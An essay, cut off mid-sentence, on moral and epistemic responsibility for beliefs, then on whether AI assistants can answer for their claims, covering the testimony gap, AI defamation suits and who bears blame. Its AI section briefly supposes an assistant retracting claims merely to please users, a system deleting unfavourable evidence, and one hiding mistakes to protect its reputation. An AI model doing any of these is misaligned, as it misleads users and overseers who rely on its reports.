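Doxastic voluntarists reject the claim about belief. They think we can believe at will, at least sometimes, and their examples usually involve unclear evidence. Carl Ginet describes a driver fifty miles from home who decides to believe that she locked the front door. Blake Roeber imagines walking towards a blurred road sign. He thinks that at some point the evidence equally supports believing that the sign says "Exit 15" and suspending judgment, and that the walker can choose between them. But even if Ginet and Roeber are right, their examples do little to justify blaming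 people for their beliefs, because we most want to blame people for beliefs they hold against clear evidence, such as seven trials against three.

Rik Peels accepts that we lack direct control over belief and explains responsibility through the influence we do have. The doctor controls how carefully she reads and whom she consults, and these affect what she comes to believe. John Locke took a similar view in the seventeenth century. He argued that the state should not punish people for their religious beliefs, because they could not change them at will, but he thought people could control their attention and gather evidence. However, this influence seems to make us responsible for our beliefs only in the way we are responsible for the state of our flat. When the patient asks the doctor how she could think the drug was safe, he is objecting to what she thinks as well as to how carefully she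 read or whom she consulted.

In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion argues that we are responsible for our beliefs, and that agency therefore cannot require the features that belief lacks. Her evidence, which she considers overwhelming, is that people constantly criticise each other's beliefs, and those criticised usually defend themselves by giving reasons instead of replying that nobody can help what they believe. Some sceptics say that believing is a state, like being tall, and not something we do. Simion replies that sitting in a chair is also a state, yet it involves our agency in a way that our height does not.

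The comparison with sitting helps, but the appeal to common practice is weaker than Simion suggests, because people have also blamed each other for things they could not help. A better answer to Alston would explain what makes belief different from height.

### Answering for a belief

Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, starts from G. E. M. Anscombe's idea that when someone does something intentionally, others can properly ask her why, meaning for what reasons. "No particular reason" answers this question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money is in your pocket. "I didn't know I was doing it" rejects the question, as "I have no pockets" would. Hieronymi suggests that asking why assumes the person has settled whether to do the thing. Likewise, a doctor who believes that a drug is safe has settled, for herself, whether it is safe. Others can therefore ask for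 her reasons, meaning the considerations that she takes to show that the drug is safe.

This also explains why she couldn't believe it for a bribe. The money would make the belief worth having, but it has no bearing on whether the drug is safe. She could perhaps make herself believe it, for instance by taking a pill that made her forget the seven trials, but she would then be manipulating her own mind rather than judging whether the drug is safe.

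Intentions are similar. Suppose a man wants to please his partner by intending to marry her, but doesn't want a wedding ever to take place. He can't form the intention, because his only reason for having it isn't a reason to marry her. Yet we hold people responsible for their intentions. Hieronymi concludes that the attitudes for which we are most fundamentally responsible could not be voluntary, because they make up our view of what is true and worth doing, and other people assess and react to that view.

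For Hieronymi, being open to the question "why?" is a minimal kind of responsibility. She also sketches a stronger epistemic kind, which she thinks is continuous with the first and which includes praise, blame and perhaps sanctions from one's epistemic community. Brown (2018), in *What is epistemic blame?*, gives an example that shows a gap between them. Two people reach a false belief through the same fallacy. One has learned to avoid the fallacy and is clever enough to spot it, while the other has never learned about it and couldn't see the mistake unaided. We can ask both of them for their reasons, but it would be unfair to be angry with the second. Whether blame is fair therefore depends partly on what a person can recognise, and someone can be open to the question "why?" without being able to recognise their mistake.

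McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, builds such abilities into his account. Unlike Hieronymi, he starts from the need for control, and he agrees with Alston that we cannot be responsible for what is wholly outside our control. But he sees no reason why this must be the same kind of control that we have over our actions. If it were, being responsible to the evidence would require the ability to ignore the evidence for a reward, which would be a strange requirement. Instead, we need *attitudinal control*, which we exercise when we revise an attitude directly in response to reasons. For example, someone who notices a wet street concludes that it has rained, without first forming an intention to believe it. Reasoning could never begin if each conclusion first required an intention to reach it, because that intention would itself have to come from reasoning.

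Most beliefs form without conscious reasoning. McHugh's example is a person's belief that a wall is white. He counts it as under her attitudinal control if she is disposed to reaffirm or revise it by reasoning, say after learning that something is wrong with her eyes.

McHugh also rejects the idea that we are responsible for whatever reflects our character. If a brain injury has left someone unable to care about other people's suffering, that may show something bad about her, but she can't help it. Attributionists disagree, because they think that owning an attitude is enough to make someone responsible for it.

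### Guidance control

McHugh adapts his account from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 proposed that moral responsibility requires *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons to a moderate degree. A mechanism here is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. The definition has three parts:

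- Ownership: the mechanism belongs to the person. A neural implant that took over her behaviour without her knowledge would not qualify.
- Receptivity: there are possible situations in which the same mechanism operates, she has sufficient reason to act differently, and she recognises that reason. Her pattern of recognition must also make sense, so that she does not see some reasons and miss others at random.
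- Reactivity: in at least one such situation, she also acts differently because of that reason.

All this concerns what the person would do if things were different, so she need not respond to any good reason on the actual occasion. The condition that the mechanism stay the same is meant to handle a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt invented. Suppose a manipulator stands ready to force someone's decision but never has to, because she makes the decision he wants on her own. She could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems responsible, since her own deliberation produced the decision. We learn nothing about that deliberation from what she would have done under the manipulator's control.

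For belief, McHugh replaces moral reasons with epistemic ones. Paranoid delusions fail receptivity because the believer explains away any objection. An unconscious prejudice that someone sincerely disowns fails reactivity because it persists even though the person judges that no good reason supports it. Small children do not yet own their mechanisms in the required sense, so McHugh does not hold them responsible for any of their beliefs. But someone can be responsible for wishful thinking if she would resist the comforting conclusion in some situations.

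The doctor passes McHugh's test if she would have changed her mind had a colleague shown her the seven reports and insisted on discussing them, even though she ignored them when she was alone. That seems right. But the test states only a necessary condition for responsibility, and *The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation* argues that it could not be sufficient, because a belief can respond to reasons in McHugh's way without the believer being responsible for it.

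### Forced confessions

Jennifer Lackey's book *Criminal Testimonial Injustice* (2023), which Simion discusses at length, is about people who falsely confess to crimes under police questioning. Lackey holds that speakers exercise epistemic agency in giving testimony when their testimony responds to reasons or evidence. For example, you exercise this agency if someone shows you good data on climate change and you then say that humans are causing it. Lackey describes three ways an interrogation can undermine this agency.

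Interrogators *bypass* it when they wear a suspect down with isolation, hunger, lack of sleep and prolonged questioning. This treatment puts him in a state in which he will confess, without giving him any evidence that he committed the crime.

Interrogators exploit a suspect's ability to reason when they lie to him. If he trusts the police, he may come to believe that he did something he has no memory of doing. His reasoning may be perfectly good, and the interrogators rely on it to get him from their false premises to a false conclusion.

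They *subvert* it when they leave him no real alternative. A suspect who faces execution unless he confesses technically has a choice, as does someone handing over a wallet at gunpoint, but he confesses in response to the threat rather than to the evidence about what he did.

### Liars, bigots and blocked capacities

Simion accepts that these people are victims of an injustice, but thinks Lackey's account of agency also excuses people who deserve no excuse. One is the liar, whose statement doesn't respond to the evidence either. Another is George, who ignores what women tell him, and so believes his male colleague Dan, a notorious liar on some subject, over Anna, an expert on it. If people exercise epistemic agency only when they actually respond to reasons, George isn't exercising his at all, just like the exhausted suspect. Simion compares George with a driver who exercises his moral agency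 very badly by carrying on to a party when he sees a child drowning.

Fischer and Ravizza's account looks at how people would respond in other situations, but this doesn't separate liars from suspects, since most of both would respond to reasons in some of those situations. We can even suppose that a liar and a worn-out suspect have exactly the same dispositions and differ only in what has happened to them. One could reply that the interrogation is part of the mechanism that produced the confession, so the suspect's mechanism differs from the liar's. Simion answers that, on this account, a suspect who confesses to avoid execution would still come out the same as someone who lies for his own advantage.

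She regards a different objection as more serious. Someone with a strong enough disposition to lie for no good reason would fail the reactivity condition, and so would escape responsibility because the disposition was so strong. This objection is less convincing, because reactivity requires a response in only one possible situation. The liar would have to be someone whom no reason could ever stop. Such a person looks a lot like someone with a compulsion, and we usually excuse compulsions.

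Simion's own account, *Exercise Minimalism*, says that an action is an exercise of a person's epistemic agency just in case:

1. epistemic norms govern the action;
2. the person has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the epistemic reasons that those norms generate.

"Action" here includes states such as believing. The first clause connects the action to the right kind of norm. An epistemic norm, such as the norm of believing in line with the evidence, governs beliefs and assertions whether or not the person is trying to follow it. A pianist watching television has an unobstructed capacity to play the piano but isn't exercising it, because she can choose whether to play. Simion thinks nobody can opt out of epistemic norms in this way.

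The second clause depends on a distinction between a capacity and an ability. A virtuoso under water has lost the ability to play the piano, but she still has the capacity and will be able to play again on dry land. A bad situation can block a capacity, as it does here, and so can the person's own bad condition, which Simion, following Ernest Sosa, calls bad shape. In her examples, someone locked in a car cannot save a drowning child, and neither can someone with a broken leg. Either obstruction can be the person's own fault. If I lock myself in the car as soon as I see the child, or quickly drink a bottle of wine, I am to blame for not saving the child, even though by then I am unable to.

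The doctor could likewise end up unable to respond to the seven reports in several ways:

| What blocks her capacity | Not her fault | Her own fault |
|---|---|---|
| Her situation | A colleague hides the seven reports | She has her secretary throw away anything unfavourable |
| Her own condition | Someone has drugged her coffee | She reads the reports drunk |

If nothing blocks her capacity and she simply skims the reports, her belief is a bad exercise of her epistemic agency.

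Exercise Minimalism separates most of Lackey's cases from ordinary lies. Nothing obstructs a liar's capacity to exercise epistemic agency, whereas exhaustion blocks the worn-out suspect's, so he is not responsible for his false confession. The deceived suspect does exercise his epistemic agency, but nobody would blame him for reasoning well from a detective's lies, so exercising it can't be enough for blame. The suspect who faces execution can still weigh the evidence, but he has much stronger practical reasons to confess. Simion thinks he is right to put practical reasons first, unlike the driver on his way to the party.

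George is a harder case for her because she says that his prejudice blocks his capacity. His belief then isn't an exercise of his epistemic agency, which is the same objection she raised to Lackey's account. On her account, he is responsible only because he is at fault for becoming prejudiced. Perhaps he is at fault, but that is far from obvious if he absorbed the prejudice as a child from everyone around him. It might be better to say that a prejudice of this ordinary kind makes it harder, but not impossible, for George to listen to Anna. His capacity would then not be blocked, and his belief would be a bad exercise of it.

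### What epistemic blame is

Brown's main example of epistemic blame is Laurence BonJour's character Maud. Maud is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that she is, and her clairvoyance leads her to believe that the President is in New York. The television shows apparently live pictures of him in Washington. Maud understands that this is excellent evidence against her belief, and she also knows the scientific case against clairvoyance, but she dismisses both. Her friends might well get angry and ask how she can be so stupid, but they wouldn't punish her or expect an apology, because she hasn't wronged anyone.

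Brown adapts her account from George Sher's theory of moral blame. On this account, to blame Maud is to believe that she violated an epistemic norm without an excuse, to wish that she had not, and to have the feelings and tendencies that this frustrated wish normally produces, such as anger and an urge to rebuke her. Nobody can change what Maud has already believed, so her friends keep pointing at the television to make her appreciate the evidence she ignored.

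The wish that the other person had believed better is the most doubtful part of this account. Brown considers a politician who blames an opponent for believing, against the evidence, that voters will support a tax rise, but who is delighted because the mistake will lose the opponent votes. In defence of Sher, Brown suggests that the politician either weakly wishes the opponent had believed better or is only pretending to blame him. This is possible, but it seems more natural to say that the politician does blame his opponent and is glad of the chance to do so.

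Boult's account doesn't require the wish. According to Buckley, Boult thinks that we have a general epistemic relationship with other people, as informants and partners in inquiry, and that we normally presume we can trust what they tell us. To blame someone epistemically is to judge that they have fallen short in this relationship, for instance by being dogmatic, and to withdraw some of that trust. Kauppinen describes something similar as subtracting credibility points. He reserves the word "blame" for morality, but he thinks that subtracting these points does hold people accountable, because nobody with any self-respect wants to be treated like a child whose word doesn't count.

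On Boult's view, a patient could blame the doctor calmly, just by seeking a second opinion next time because he thought she had been careless with the reports. He would not be blaming her if he went to another doctor only because that doctor was a heart specialist.

All these accounts distinguish blaming someone from judging that their belief is bad. We can call a belief bad in much the way we call a knife bad, because it lacks the qualities it should have. Brown's less able reasoner has a belief that is bad in this way, since it rests on a fallacy, but she is not to blame for it. We can also judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. Buckley points out that we might recognise that a man has ignored the evidence on climate change and still keep trusting him, perhaps to give him a second chance.

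Cardiff University's *Can People Be Epistemically Blameworthy?* (2023), a blog post based on a paper by Adam Piovarchy, explains that epistemic blame shows others that we care about a norm and won't put up with violations of it. It also hurts its target, though less than moral blame does, since disappointment and lost trust can only hurt so much. Because people want to avoid being blamed, they have a reason to become better at handling evidence. The post adds that a separate notion of epistemic blame might reduce the total amount of blame in politics. We could say that an uncle who takes a conspiracy theory seriously has no evidence for it, without needing to find a moral fault in him.

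Brown denies that such benefits are enough to justify blame. Shouting at the less able reasoner might make her more cautious, and publicly blaming a doctor for a fallacy she never committed might frighten other doctors into taking care. Both would be unfair even if they worked. But Brown's view doesn't have to conflict with the Cardiff post. The good effects of epistemic blame may explain why we have the practice, while who deserves blame on a particular occasion depends on fairness.

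### What has to be added to ownership

Together, these authors add four conditions to owning a belief, though they don't agree on all of them. Answerability requires a grasp of epistemic norms, a capacity to revise the belief and a place in a practice of giving reasons. A fair opportunity to revise matters mainly for accountability, because blame burdens the believer.

- *Grasp of epistemic norms.* McHugh requires this because he thinks norms make demands only on those whom they can guide. Dogs can be loyal, for example, but they have no duty to be. Simion includes it in the capacity to respond to the reasons that norms generate, and Brown relies on it when she excuses the reasoner who cannot see the fallacy. The believer doesn't have to be able to state the norms. It is enough if the doctor can see that seven trials against a drug count against calling it safe.
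- *Capacity to revise.* Fischer and Ravizza require a version of this for actions, and McHugh and Simion require it for beliefs. Hieronymi expects a rational person to give up a belief once she sees that her reasons for it are inadequate, but she does not make the capacity a separate test.
- *Fair opportunity to revise.* Simion requires this when she says that the capacity must be unobstructed, with an exception for people who caused the obstruction themselves. Brown mentions a similar view from David Brink and Dana Nelkin, who make responsibility depend on the quality of a person's opportunity to do otherwise. McHugh has no separate condition of this kind. His test asks how someone would respond if her evidence were different, and she can pass it without ever having had a chance to get that evidence.
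- *Standing in a practice of giving reasons.* Others must be able to ask the believer for reasons and treat the reply as hers. Hieronymi's minimal responsibility consists in being open to this request. Boult and Kauppinen require more, because the believer must also have some credibility to lose. For McHugh and Simion, by contrast, responsibility depends on the believer's own capacities and circumstances, so a castaway with nobody to answer to could still be responsible for ignoring the evidence of an approaching storm.

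## Whether an AI system can answer for its claims

If a doctor asks an AI assistant why it called a drug safe, it will give some reasons, and if she objects, it may well retract the claim and apologize. A human colleague who did this would be answering for the claim, but many philosophers deny that the assistant is doing so. They think a colleague takes on an obligation by speaking, and that a machine cannot take on obligations.

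### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from a view that most writers on AI ethics share, that machines are not responsible for what they do, and draw a conclusion about when anyone should believe a machine. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To assert something is to act. The speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim with reasons.
2. Only a moral agent, someone whom others can hold responsible, can take on such a commitment.
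3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason for belief unless some person accepts responsibility for it.

They call the result a *testimony gap*. The name echoes the older term "responsibility gap", which refers to cases where a machine does harm and no person had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

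The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that what a claim means depends on what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that something is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium, and others can object if the speaker doesn't. Actions can follow from a claim too. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't think to grab a favourite toy and flee. Brandom concludes that the child does not really mean it.

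A representationalist could agree that speakers commit themselves by asserting things, but deny that these commitments give words their meaning. Suppose, though, that Brandom is right that they do. Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and not green, but could not stop at a red light. This was a reasonable point about a program that only produced text, but it is weaker now that language models also work as agents. A coding agent that reports a failing test and then repairs the code is doing what its report implies it should.

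The second premise seems to conflate moral responsibility with responsibility for thinking well. Sparrow and Flenady say that someone who makes careless claims can face, among other things, criticism, shame at having missed an obvious detail and exclusion from later discussions. These are mostly responses to bad thinking, like the anger of Maud's friends when she ignored the television, and they need not involve any moral wrong. A man who cannot grasp moral reasons at all can still tell the police which way a car went, and they can question him and catch him in a contradiction. Sparrow and Flenady might answer that remorse is at least conceivable in a human being, which is all their account of moral agency requires. But it is hard to see how that makes the man a better witness.

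They defend the third premise by pointing to the body's role in expressing remorse. We distinguish remorse from irritation, they argue, by someone's face and tone of voice, and if something that looked like a filing cabinet said it felt remorse, we would have no idea what it meant. They admit that this is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would serve them equally well. The premise therefore depends heavily on the agreement of other writers. The four statements they quote in its support date from 2006 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so someone has to check whether the reasons behind them still apply.

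The conclusion is also stronger than the argument supports. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks "Rawk! That is red!" at red things. Brandom grants that a hearer can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the squawk reliably accompanies red things. The squawk therefore gives the hearer a reason for belief, and only the hearer, who has noticed the pattern, has to vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady similarly accept that a person can watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something and form beliefs on that basis, though the person is then responsible for doing so.

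The parrot cannot respond to an objection. If a colleague tells the doctor that the drug is safe and a cardiologist disputes it, the doctor can refer the cardiologist to the colleague. If the testimony gap is real, she cannot do the same with an AI assistant, however reliable it is.

### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping, in which each participant keeps track of what the others are committed to and whether they are entitled to it. If a doctor says that a drug is safe and later that it damages the heart, her listeners notice the conflict and expect her to give up one of the claims. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people talk with language models, only the people keep score. The argument rests on three conditions: only the receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable for the consequences, and an output has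 no standing until someone takes it up. On this view, a "hallucination", a fluent but false output, is a sentence that came without any entitlement, rather than a failure of reasoning. According to Fenoglio, better models make the asymmetry easier to forget but do not reduce it.

An obvious objection is that assistants seem to keep score quite well. If a user contradicts themselves, an assistant may point this out and ask which statement is right. Fenoglio replies that the criterion is "not behavioral but positional". To undertake a commitment is to have a place in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. No behaviour can show that a system has such a place, just as no test of medical knowledge could show that someone holds a medical licence.

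But medical boards can license new people, largely because of what those people know and can do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the required kind of position. If they could, the asymmetry is a fact about present institutions. It would then be misleading to call it independent of capability, because anyone deciding whether to admit a system would have to consider how well it handles challenges. The argument shows that skill alone doesn't give a system standing, but it doesn't rule out a skilled system acquiring it.

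### Responding to norms and owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton concedes more to AI systems. A user in one example asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and mentions a replica of the tower with a cowboy hat. Leighton counts this as real participation in language because the model took in what the user said, repaired a misunderstanding and adjusted its answer. Leighton calls the model "norm-sensitive", meaning that it responds to norms.

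Leighton denies that it is "norm-responsible", which would require it to own the norms. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user corrects it. The model agrees that the capital is Canberra and says sorry. It does so, on Leighton's account, because the people who rated answers during post-training preferred admissions of error. If the user starts a new conversation and asks again, the model may say Sydney again, so it has not really revised anything. A norm-responsible speaker would do four things that Leighton thinks current models cannot:

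- recognise a claim as its own commitment
- see that it made a mistake, and not just produce the words of an apology
- understand the reasons it gives as a defence of the claim
- bear the consequences of being wrong

How damaging the Sydney example is depends on which entity holds the belief. If each conversation is a separate believer, the second doesn't have to honour the first one's retraction, just as one doctor doesn't have to honour another's. But a mistake about Australia would come from the weights and could recur in many conversations, so the model speaking as the Assistant is a better candidate for the believer. It would then be repeating an error it had admitted. That is a defect, but forgetting a correction is different from never having accepted it. A man with severe amnesia can sincerely concede a point in the morning and make the same mistake in the afternoon.

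Some assistants can now look up what they said in earlier sessions. Leighton argues that retrieving a statement is not owning it, since the old text only becomes more context for the next prediction. Nor does a system own its written-out reasoning, which may support an action in one conversation and oppose it in another without any apparent difficulty. To own its claims, a system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says later, and resolve any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something. Much of this is observable. An assistant that kept a log of its claims, noticed that a new answer contradicted an old one, and told the affected users which was wrong would meet most of Leighton's requirements. No evidence could establish ownership if we still dismissed this behavior as only predicting text.

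Leighton isn't consistent about whether such a system is possible. Leighton says the analysis concerns "current GPT-like architectures", yet describes the gap as "not an engineering deficiency" but a conceptual distinction between a tool and an agent. The two statements are compatible if the distinction is conceptual but a system could still change from a tool into an agent, as a bachelor can become a husband.

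*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, cannot be responsible agents. It argues that responsibility requires an agent to author and bear commitments, which a system that generates each token from probabilities cannot do. The argument moves too quickly from how a system works at the lowest level to what it cannot do, much like the redescription fallacy. A description of a doctor's neurons wouldn't mention commitments either, but doctors can still make them.

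### Could machines be more responsible than people?

Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, reverse the argument from control. People have two possible excuses for their beliefs: they cannot believe at will, and their memory, time and reasoning are limited. Ma and Valton suggest that neither excuse applies as easily to AI. A future system might delete information from its own memory, which no human can do just by choosing to. It would also process more information and avoid some common errors, such as favouring evidence that confirms existing beliefs. If having fewer limits makes a believer more responsible, such a system would be more responsible than we are. Ma and Valton are speculating about the future, and say that for now responsibility will generally lie with the designers or deployers of AI.

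If McHugh is right that the relevant control consists in revising beliefs in response to reasons, the power to delete evidence adds nothing to it. A system that erased the seven unfavourable reports so that it could go on calling the drug safe would be like Hieronymi's believer who takes a pill to forget the evidence. The system would still be at fault for the deletion, as a doctor is when she has her secretary throw away anything unfavourable. More control over one's memory therefore brings more ways to be responsible for one's ignorance, which is part of what Ma and Valton want.

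Their better argument is that an AI system that processes ten reports in seconds lacks a busy doctor's excuse of having had no time to read them. But a language model that learned from human writing may also have learned human errors, so one would have to test whether it reasons with fewer biases than people do.

The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, thinks present models already meet most of the conditions for moral responsibility. The argument rests on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has prior causes. timfduffy argues that models have about as much free will as people, since weights, context and chance determine what models do, just as genes, environment and chance determine what people do. timfduffy also argues that models consider reasons and change their minds more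 when the argument is better.

The comparison with genes shows at most that having causes doesn't disqualify a model, and it doesn't disqualify a thermostat either. The argument therefore depends on the claim about reasons, which timfduffy offers as an observation, without a systematic test. A model that gave up a correct claim as readily for a user's irritation as for seven trial reports would be easy to persuade, but it would fail Fischer and Ravizza's condition of receptivity.

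*The Specification Trap* (2025) also applies Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control to AI, and notes that this doesn't require settling whether AI is conscious. But it holds that if a system's responsiveness to reasons consists entirely in optimisation against a frozen reward signal, the system fits the description of responding to reasons without really doing so. That seems too strict. The reward shapes the system during training. When the system later reads a trial report that didn't exist then, it has to apply what it learned to reasons that nobody rewarded it for noticing. People's reasoning was also shaped by pressures that operated long before they were born, and that doesn't stop them from really responding to reasons.

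### What an assistant can do when someone objects

Until recently, anyone who could give reasons could also answer for what they said, so there was little need to ask whether something could do the first without the second. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* observes that language models now raise this question. One reply is that models cannot make amends or pay penalties, nobody can compel them to do anything, and they do not continue to exist as a coherent thing, though some of these limitations matter more than others.

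Within one conversation, an assistant can do a good deal to answer for its claims. If a doctor asks why it called a drug safe, it can cite three favourable trials, and the doctor can check whether they support the claim. The reasons it gives may not be what produced the claim, as Freedman and Toni found with small models. People also misreport their reasons, but a doctor who relied on the assistant would want to know how often the assistant does.

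The assistant can also retract a claim, though this means something only if it doesn't retract everything. The doctor could test this by falsely claiming that an unnamed expert disagrees, then pasting the seven unfavourable reports into a fresh conversation. If the assistant retracts the claim only when shown the reports, it is responding to reasons. If it retracts the claim both times, it is just agreeing with her, and Leighton's explanation in terms of what raters liked would fit very well. The assistant can also resolve contradictions. When the doctor points out that its advice to a patient with a weak heart conflicts with its claim about safety, it can say which of the two it now rejects and change the other answers that depended on it.

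An AI system could be answerable for its claims, in a fairly modest sense, for as long as the conversation lasts. Accountability is harder to achieve because it requires something that continues to exist after the mistake.

*Lasting memory* is the missing ability that could most obviously be added. Operators can store an assistant's earlier claims and supply them again, and developers can retrain a model that keeps repeating an error. Making amends also depends partly on memory. An assistant that could look up which doctors had received a false answer and write to them would be making useful amends, even if it couldn't pay for a patient's treatment.

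Giving an AI system a *stake in its reputation* is harder. Developers could train a model to protect its credibility, or an operator could send fewer questions to assistants with poor records. This might be unwise, since a system that wanted to protect its reputation would have a motive to hide its mistakes. But Butlin and Viebahn would ask whether losing credibility is bad for the system itself, which depends on whether it has interests. On the reward-based theory of desire that Altehenger and colleagues drew on, a machine could have desires, and so perhaps interests. If interests require conscious experience, it isn't obvious that any change to the operator's software would supply them. The lack of a stake may also be contingent, but nobody knows how to tell when a system has acquired one.

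*Sanctions* already exist, in a sense. A hospital can stop consulting an assistant about drugs, restrict what it may do or replace it, and these measures protect patients whether or not they hold the assistant accountable. But they may fall on the wrong thing. If the believer was one conversation, it has usually ended by the time anyone discovers the error, and the hospital can act only on the model or on later conversations. timfduffy leans towards holding the specific instance responsible, and finds it unfair to hold one instance accountable for another's actions. He also opposes using responsibility to justify rewards and punishments for models, which leaves the responsible instance with hardly any consequences. Sanctions make more sense against a persistent believer, such as a model whose false claim comes from its weights, or a deployed system with a permanent database. Even then, Sparrow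 and Flenady would say that something that cannot suffer cannot be punished. They are probably right about punishment, but losing trust is a sanction that doesn't obviously require suffering.

### Who answers if the assistant cannot

A patient harmed by bad advice needs someone who can explain it, put it right and perhaps pay compensation. Leighton divides the responsibility among people. Developers answer for their choice of training data and for whether they disclose known limitations, deployers for where they use the system and what safeguards they add, and users for how far they rely on it without checking.

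Sparrow and Flenady think that a person can turn an output into something like testimony by *vouching* for it. The person needs the right qualifications and some way of telling whether the machine works properly, but not a complete account of its inner workings. A record of reliable answers, observed by someone whose judgment other experts respect, may be enough. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the person who vouched for it can't just blame the machine and still has to defend having relied on it. A hospital pharmacist might test an assistant on several hundred drug questions and vouch for its answers in general, but the tests would be much weaker support for its answers about one new drug with conflicting trials. Sparrow and Flenady also see a danger of injustice, since institutions may hold people responsible for claims they never agreed to vouch for or couldn't check. They think the community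 can always withdraw its permission to rely on a machine, as later judges can overturn a precedent, so the testimony gap is only ever "plastered over".

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that in some cases no human being can answer for what a chatbot says. A speech act is an act a person performs by speaking, such as asserting, promising or ordering, and it creates obligations to particular people. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sunday, she owes it to you, not to the public, to be right. Many philosophers say that a company performs such acts through its chatbot, as a client may speak through a lawyer. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology, not Alexa.

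Löhr imagines an Alexa 2.0 that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. You tell it to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because the manual warned that Alexa would make mistakes while it learned. You were promised something, but apparently not by Amazon or its engineers. Löhr calls this a *speech-act responsibility gap* and sees two solutions. We can broaden our notion of responsibility to include the chatbot, or we can deny that it speaks, but then we have no words for what it does. Löhr prefers the first.

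The gap looks narrower than this. The example depends on a product that keeps changing as its owner uses it, whereas a conversation with a current assistant ordinarily leaves its weights unchanged. Lack of control over each sentence doesn't normally excuse a company either, since a newspaper can owe its readers a correction for a columnist's mistake that no editor foresaw. We also have terms for something short of full speech, such as Williams and Bayne's "proto-assertion". Löhr is right that the doctor's complaint is first of all about what the assistant told *her*, and she may reasonably demand a correction from the assistant itself, though she will have to seek compensation elsewhere.

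The doctor may also have to answer for how she used the reply. The University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models* summarises research by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues on an asymmetry between credit and blame. People who use a language model cannot take full credit for good results, but it still seems right to blame them for harmful uses or for carelessness in checking. The doctor can't claim the insight behind a brilliant diagnosis that the assistant gave her, but she is careless if she repeats to a patient that the drug is safe without looking at any evidence. The asymmetry is fair where checking is practical. If she could check the answer only by finding and reading every trial herself, the assistant would have saved her no work, and part of the blame should move to whoever told her she could rely on it.

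International bodies have mostly insisted that responsibility stay with people. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics requires that moral and legal responsibility always be attributable to human actors, and the World Health Organization asks for clear roles and ways to complain when hospitals use AI models. Yet users harmed by AI advice still have no clear and uniform legal recourse.

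In 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court found the system had mixed up the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked sources contained. The court treated Google as directly responsible because the overview was the company's own content, not a list of other people's pages. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The ruling fits the view that a company speaks through its chatbot, and it is hard to reconcile with Löhr's claim that many of a chatbot's statements belong to nobody at the company. However,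 a court can make a company liable for a text without deciding whether anyone asserted it.

American cases are less advanced. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a suit by James Keene, an author and television producer, who alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely called him a murderer serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October and has not yet proved his allegations. Google also failed in July to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but the court has not found Google liable.

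Starbuck's suit raises the question of whose state of mind matters. In American law, a public figure who sues for libel must show "actual malice": that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses Starbuck's theory that the chatbot's own statements can help prove actual malice by Google. Those statements would be good evidence only if the chatbot's training text or context contained information about what Google's staff knew. Otherwise the chatbot could only guess, even if its answer sounded like a confession.

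## Counterevidence the believer does not have

People judge each other's mistaken beliefs much as libel law's actual malice test judges false statements, treating reckless mistakes differently from innocent ones. A doctor who calls a drug safe because she threw away seven unfavourable trial reports deserves blame, but she probably wouldn't if her library had never received them. Philosophers disagree about many cases between these two, and some deny that missing reports can make the belief itself any worse.

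### Defeaters

A *defeater* is information that takes away support a belief would otherwise have. On John Pollock's classic definition, the evidence alone gives a person a reason to believe something, but the evidence and the defeater together do not. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false, as the seven unfavourable trials are for the belief that the drug is safe. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the existing evidence is poor. For instance, the doctor might learn that the manufacturer had picked the three favourable trials from a set of ten. She would have no new trial result, but the three reports would now support her belief much less.

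Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, complains that Pollock's definition leaves out partial defeaters, which weaken a belief's support without removing it. She defines defeaters by probability instead. On her account, a fact *d* is a defeater for someone's evidence *e* for a claim *p* just in case the person is in a position to know *d* and

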